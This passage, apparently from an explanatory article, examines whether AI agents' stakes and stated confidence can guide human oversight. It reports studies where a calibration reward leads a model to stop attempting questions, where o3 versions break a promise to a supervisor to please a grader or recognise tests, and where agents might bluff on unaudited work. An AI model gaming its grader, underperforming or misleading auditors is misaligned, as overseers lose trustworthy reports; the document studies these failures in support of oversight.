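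In the experiments, a small network attached to each language model chose the wagers, not the model itself. The network read the model's internal state and learned from past payouts how much to bet. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research, but only one copy saw the relevant abstract. Accuracy was 72% when all the copies had equal weight, 79% when they were weighted by the certainty of their forecasts, and 87% with WALLA. The informed copy alone would have scored 88%.

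In another test, with artificial forecasting questions, the evidence made the informed copy less certain because it showed that the outcome was hard to predict. Weights based on certainty ranked that copy last of the four every time, while WALLA ranked it first every time. So a stake can be a much better guide than a crude measure of confidence, at least when a system has learned from results how to set it. But in both tests, the network mostly had to recognise whether its model had received extra text. When four different models answered medical exam questions without extra text, certainty identified the best model for each question better than the wagers did, though WALLA's combined answers were still more accurate.

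### What play money costs a model

A play-money penalty is part of a model's instructions, so it matters only if the model follows them or role-plays someone who minds losing. Zhou and colleagues' agents responded to a reward that was only described to them. But the models in RiskEval declined hardly any more questions when the stated penalty for errors rose a thousandfold. An overseer therefore can't assume that multiplying a play-money penalty by ten will make an agent more careful.

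A reward in training is different because it changes the model. The developer scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. This works whether or not losing matters to the model. But the resulting habits are suited to the training tasks, and bluffing carries no penalty once training ends.

Real losses fall on the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. If an operator pays a customer $100 whenever a high-stake answer is wrong, the agent may not be affected, but the operator has a reason to test it, limit its bets or replace it. The promise works like a manufacturer's warranty, which costs more to offer on an unreliable product, so it can meet Spence's condition for the agent's work as a whole. The customer still can't tell which answers are doubtful unless the operator has found a way to make the stakes match the agent's chance of being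 right. If a company uses its own agent, the payment is meaningless because the money never leaves the company.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers have used training rewards more directly than the other kinds of stake to improve models' confidence reports. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) treat a model's confidence as the size of a bet, so higher confidence gains more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. They had models answer trivia questions and then trained only the confidence reports. The reward was the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

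Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reduced its expected calibration error on trivia questions from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Asking the untrained model each question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.82, but this requires much more computing. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical exam questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on common-sense questions, where calibration didn't improve. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

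In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model's answers and confidence together. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On questions that require facts from several documents, the jointly trained model got 62% right with a calibration error of 0.03. The same model trained only to be right got 63%, but its calibration error was 0.37, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the jointly trained model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the jointly trained model's calibration error was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

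The balance between the two parts of the reward is important. If a developer rewards only calibration, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. (Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this by fixing the answers before they trained the confidence.) Suppose a right answer earns one point and the squared error has a weight of k. A model that tries its best and reports its confidence p honestly earns on average

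p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 1, as in the reward that Damani and colleagues used, this is p², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then has a higher expected reward if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets a reward of zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model with k = 2 and found this behaviour on some tasks. On one set of questions based on documents, accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for right answers alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a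 confidence of 0. An overseer who looked only at calibration might not notice that such a model had stopped attempting the questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by contrast, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. By that standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should report high confidence, which would describe its own state faithfully but wouldn't help anyone catch the mistake. They also give smaller rewards for being right and for ordinary calibration.

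### Training a model to please its grader

In all these methods a grader, usually an automatic one, determines what counts as right. A model might learn from this to be accurate, or to work out what the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards accurate answers.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking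 a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader more on average, though the trend was weaker on some tests.

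These versions of o3 came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently. The invented documents could also have favoured one side in some way the researchers didn't notice. But when the researchers instead simply told models what the grader wanted, some recognised the test and sided with the user because they thought evaluators would reward it.

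Højmark and colleagues' result suggests how stakes could mislead an overseer, although they didn't study bets. A model that follows its grader will choose the stakes it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader can tell which answers are right, those stakes may be very well calibrated. On work nobody can check, the same model has an incentive to bet heavily on whatever looks right. Its stakes would then track correctness on every audited task but not on the tasks where the overseer most needs them.

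### When several agents back the same answer

Checking whether several agents place large stakes on the same answer may help an overseer catch a bluff or a mistake, but it helps much less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 83% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, which is barely better than one agent alone.

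Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies traded on which of two answers to a question was true, and a formula set their bets from their stated confidence. The researchers estimate how many independent forecasters N agents are worth when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

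N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Markets with 5 to 40 copies got between 66% and 70% of the questions right, and a single copy got 70%.

The average correlation between four models from different developers was 0.40. At that level, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

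Part of the correlation comes from preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The test was built around common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more frequent than on other tests. Even so, an overseer should measure how often agents are wrong together before counting their stakes as separate evidence. Agents that all gain from acceptance may also share a reason to bluff.

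### Testing a stake before relying on it

An overseer can find out whether a particular agent's stakes are useful by running a trial on work with answers that someone can check:

1. Offer the same odds and a fresh budget on every item, and don't reveal results until the end, so that prices and recent luck can't affect the stakes.
2. Collect the agent's stated confidence on the same items in separate conversations. Log both signals before anyone reacts to the answers, as a careful police officer would with a witness.
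3. Choose which answers to audit at random, and include those with low stakes.
4. Work out how often each size of stake is right, separately for each model and type of task.
5. Predict correctness from stated confidence alone, then from confidence and stake together, and compare the errors on items left out of the fitting.
6. Repeat the trial after telling the agent that high stakes will let its work skip a check.
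7. Run the whole trial again after any change to the model, its prompt or its tools.

The fifth step can reveal a small improvement in score that matters in practice. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 200 answers and bets high on half of them. It gets 95 of the high-stake answers and 85 of the low-stake answers right. Using the stakes improves the Brier score only from 0.0900 to 0.0875. But an overseer with time to check 100 answers would catch 15 of the 20 mistakes by checking the low-stake answers, compared with about 10 by choosing at random.

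The trial has to be fairly large if the overseer plans to skip checks altogether. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of high-stake answers are wrong, the overseer needs to audit about 300 of them and find no mistakes. Todasco's top band had two mistakes in 170 bets, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%.

Comparing the sixth step with the original trial shows whether the agent bluffs when a high stake benefits it. If the agent places high stakes more often and is right less often when it does, the overseer shouldn't use them to decide what to check. An agent that doesn't bluff in the trial may still start later, particularly if its developer trains it on which work gets accepted, so the overseer has to keep auditing some answers at random. These audits can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 high-stake answers a week and the overseer audits 1%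 of them. If accuracy drops from 99% to 90%, a week's ten audits have a 35% chance of finding no mistakes, while about 100 wrong answers go through.
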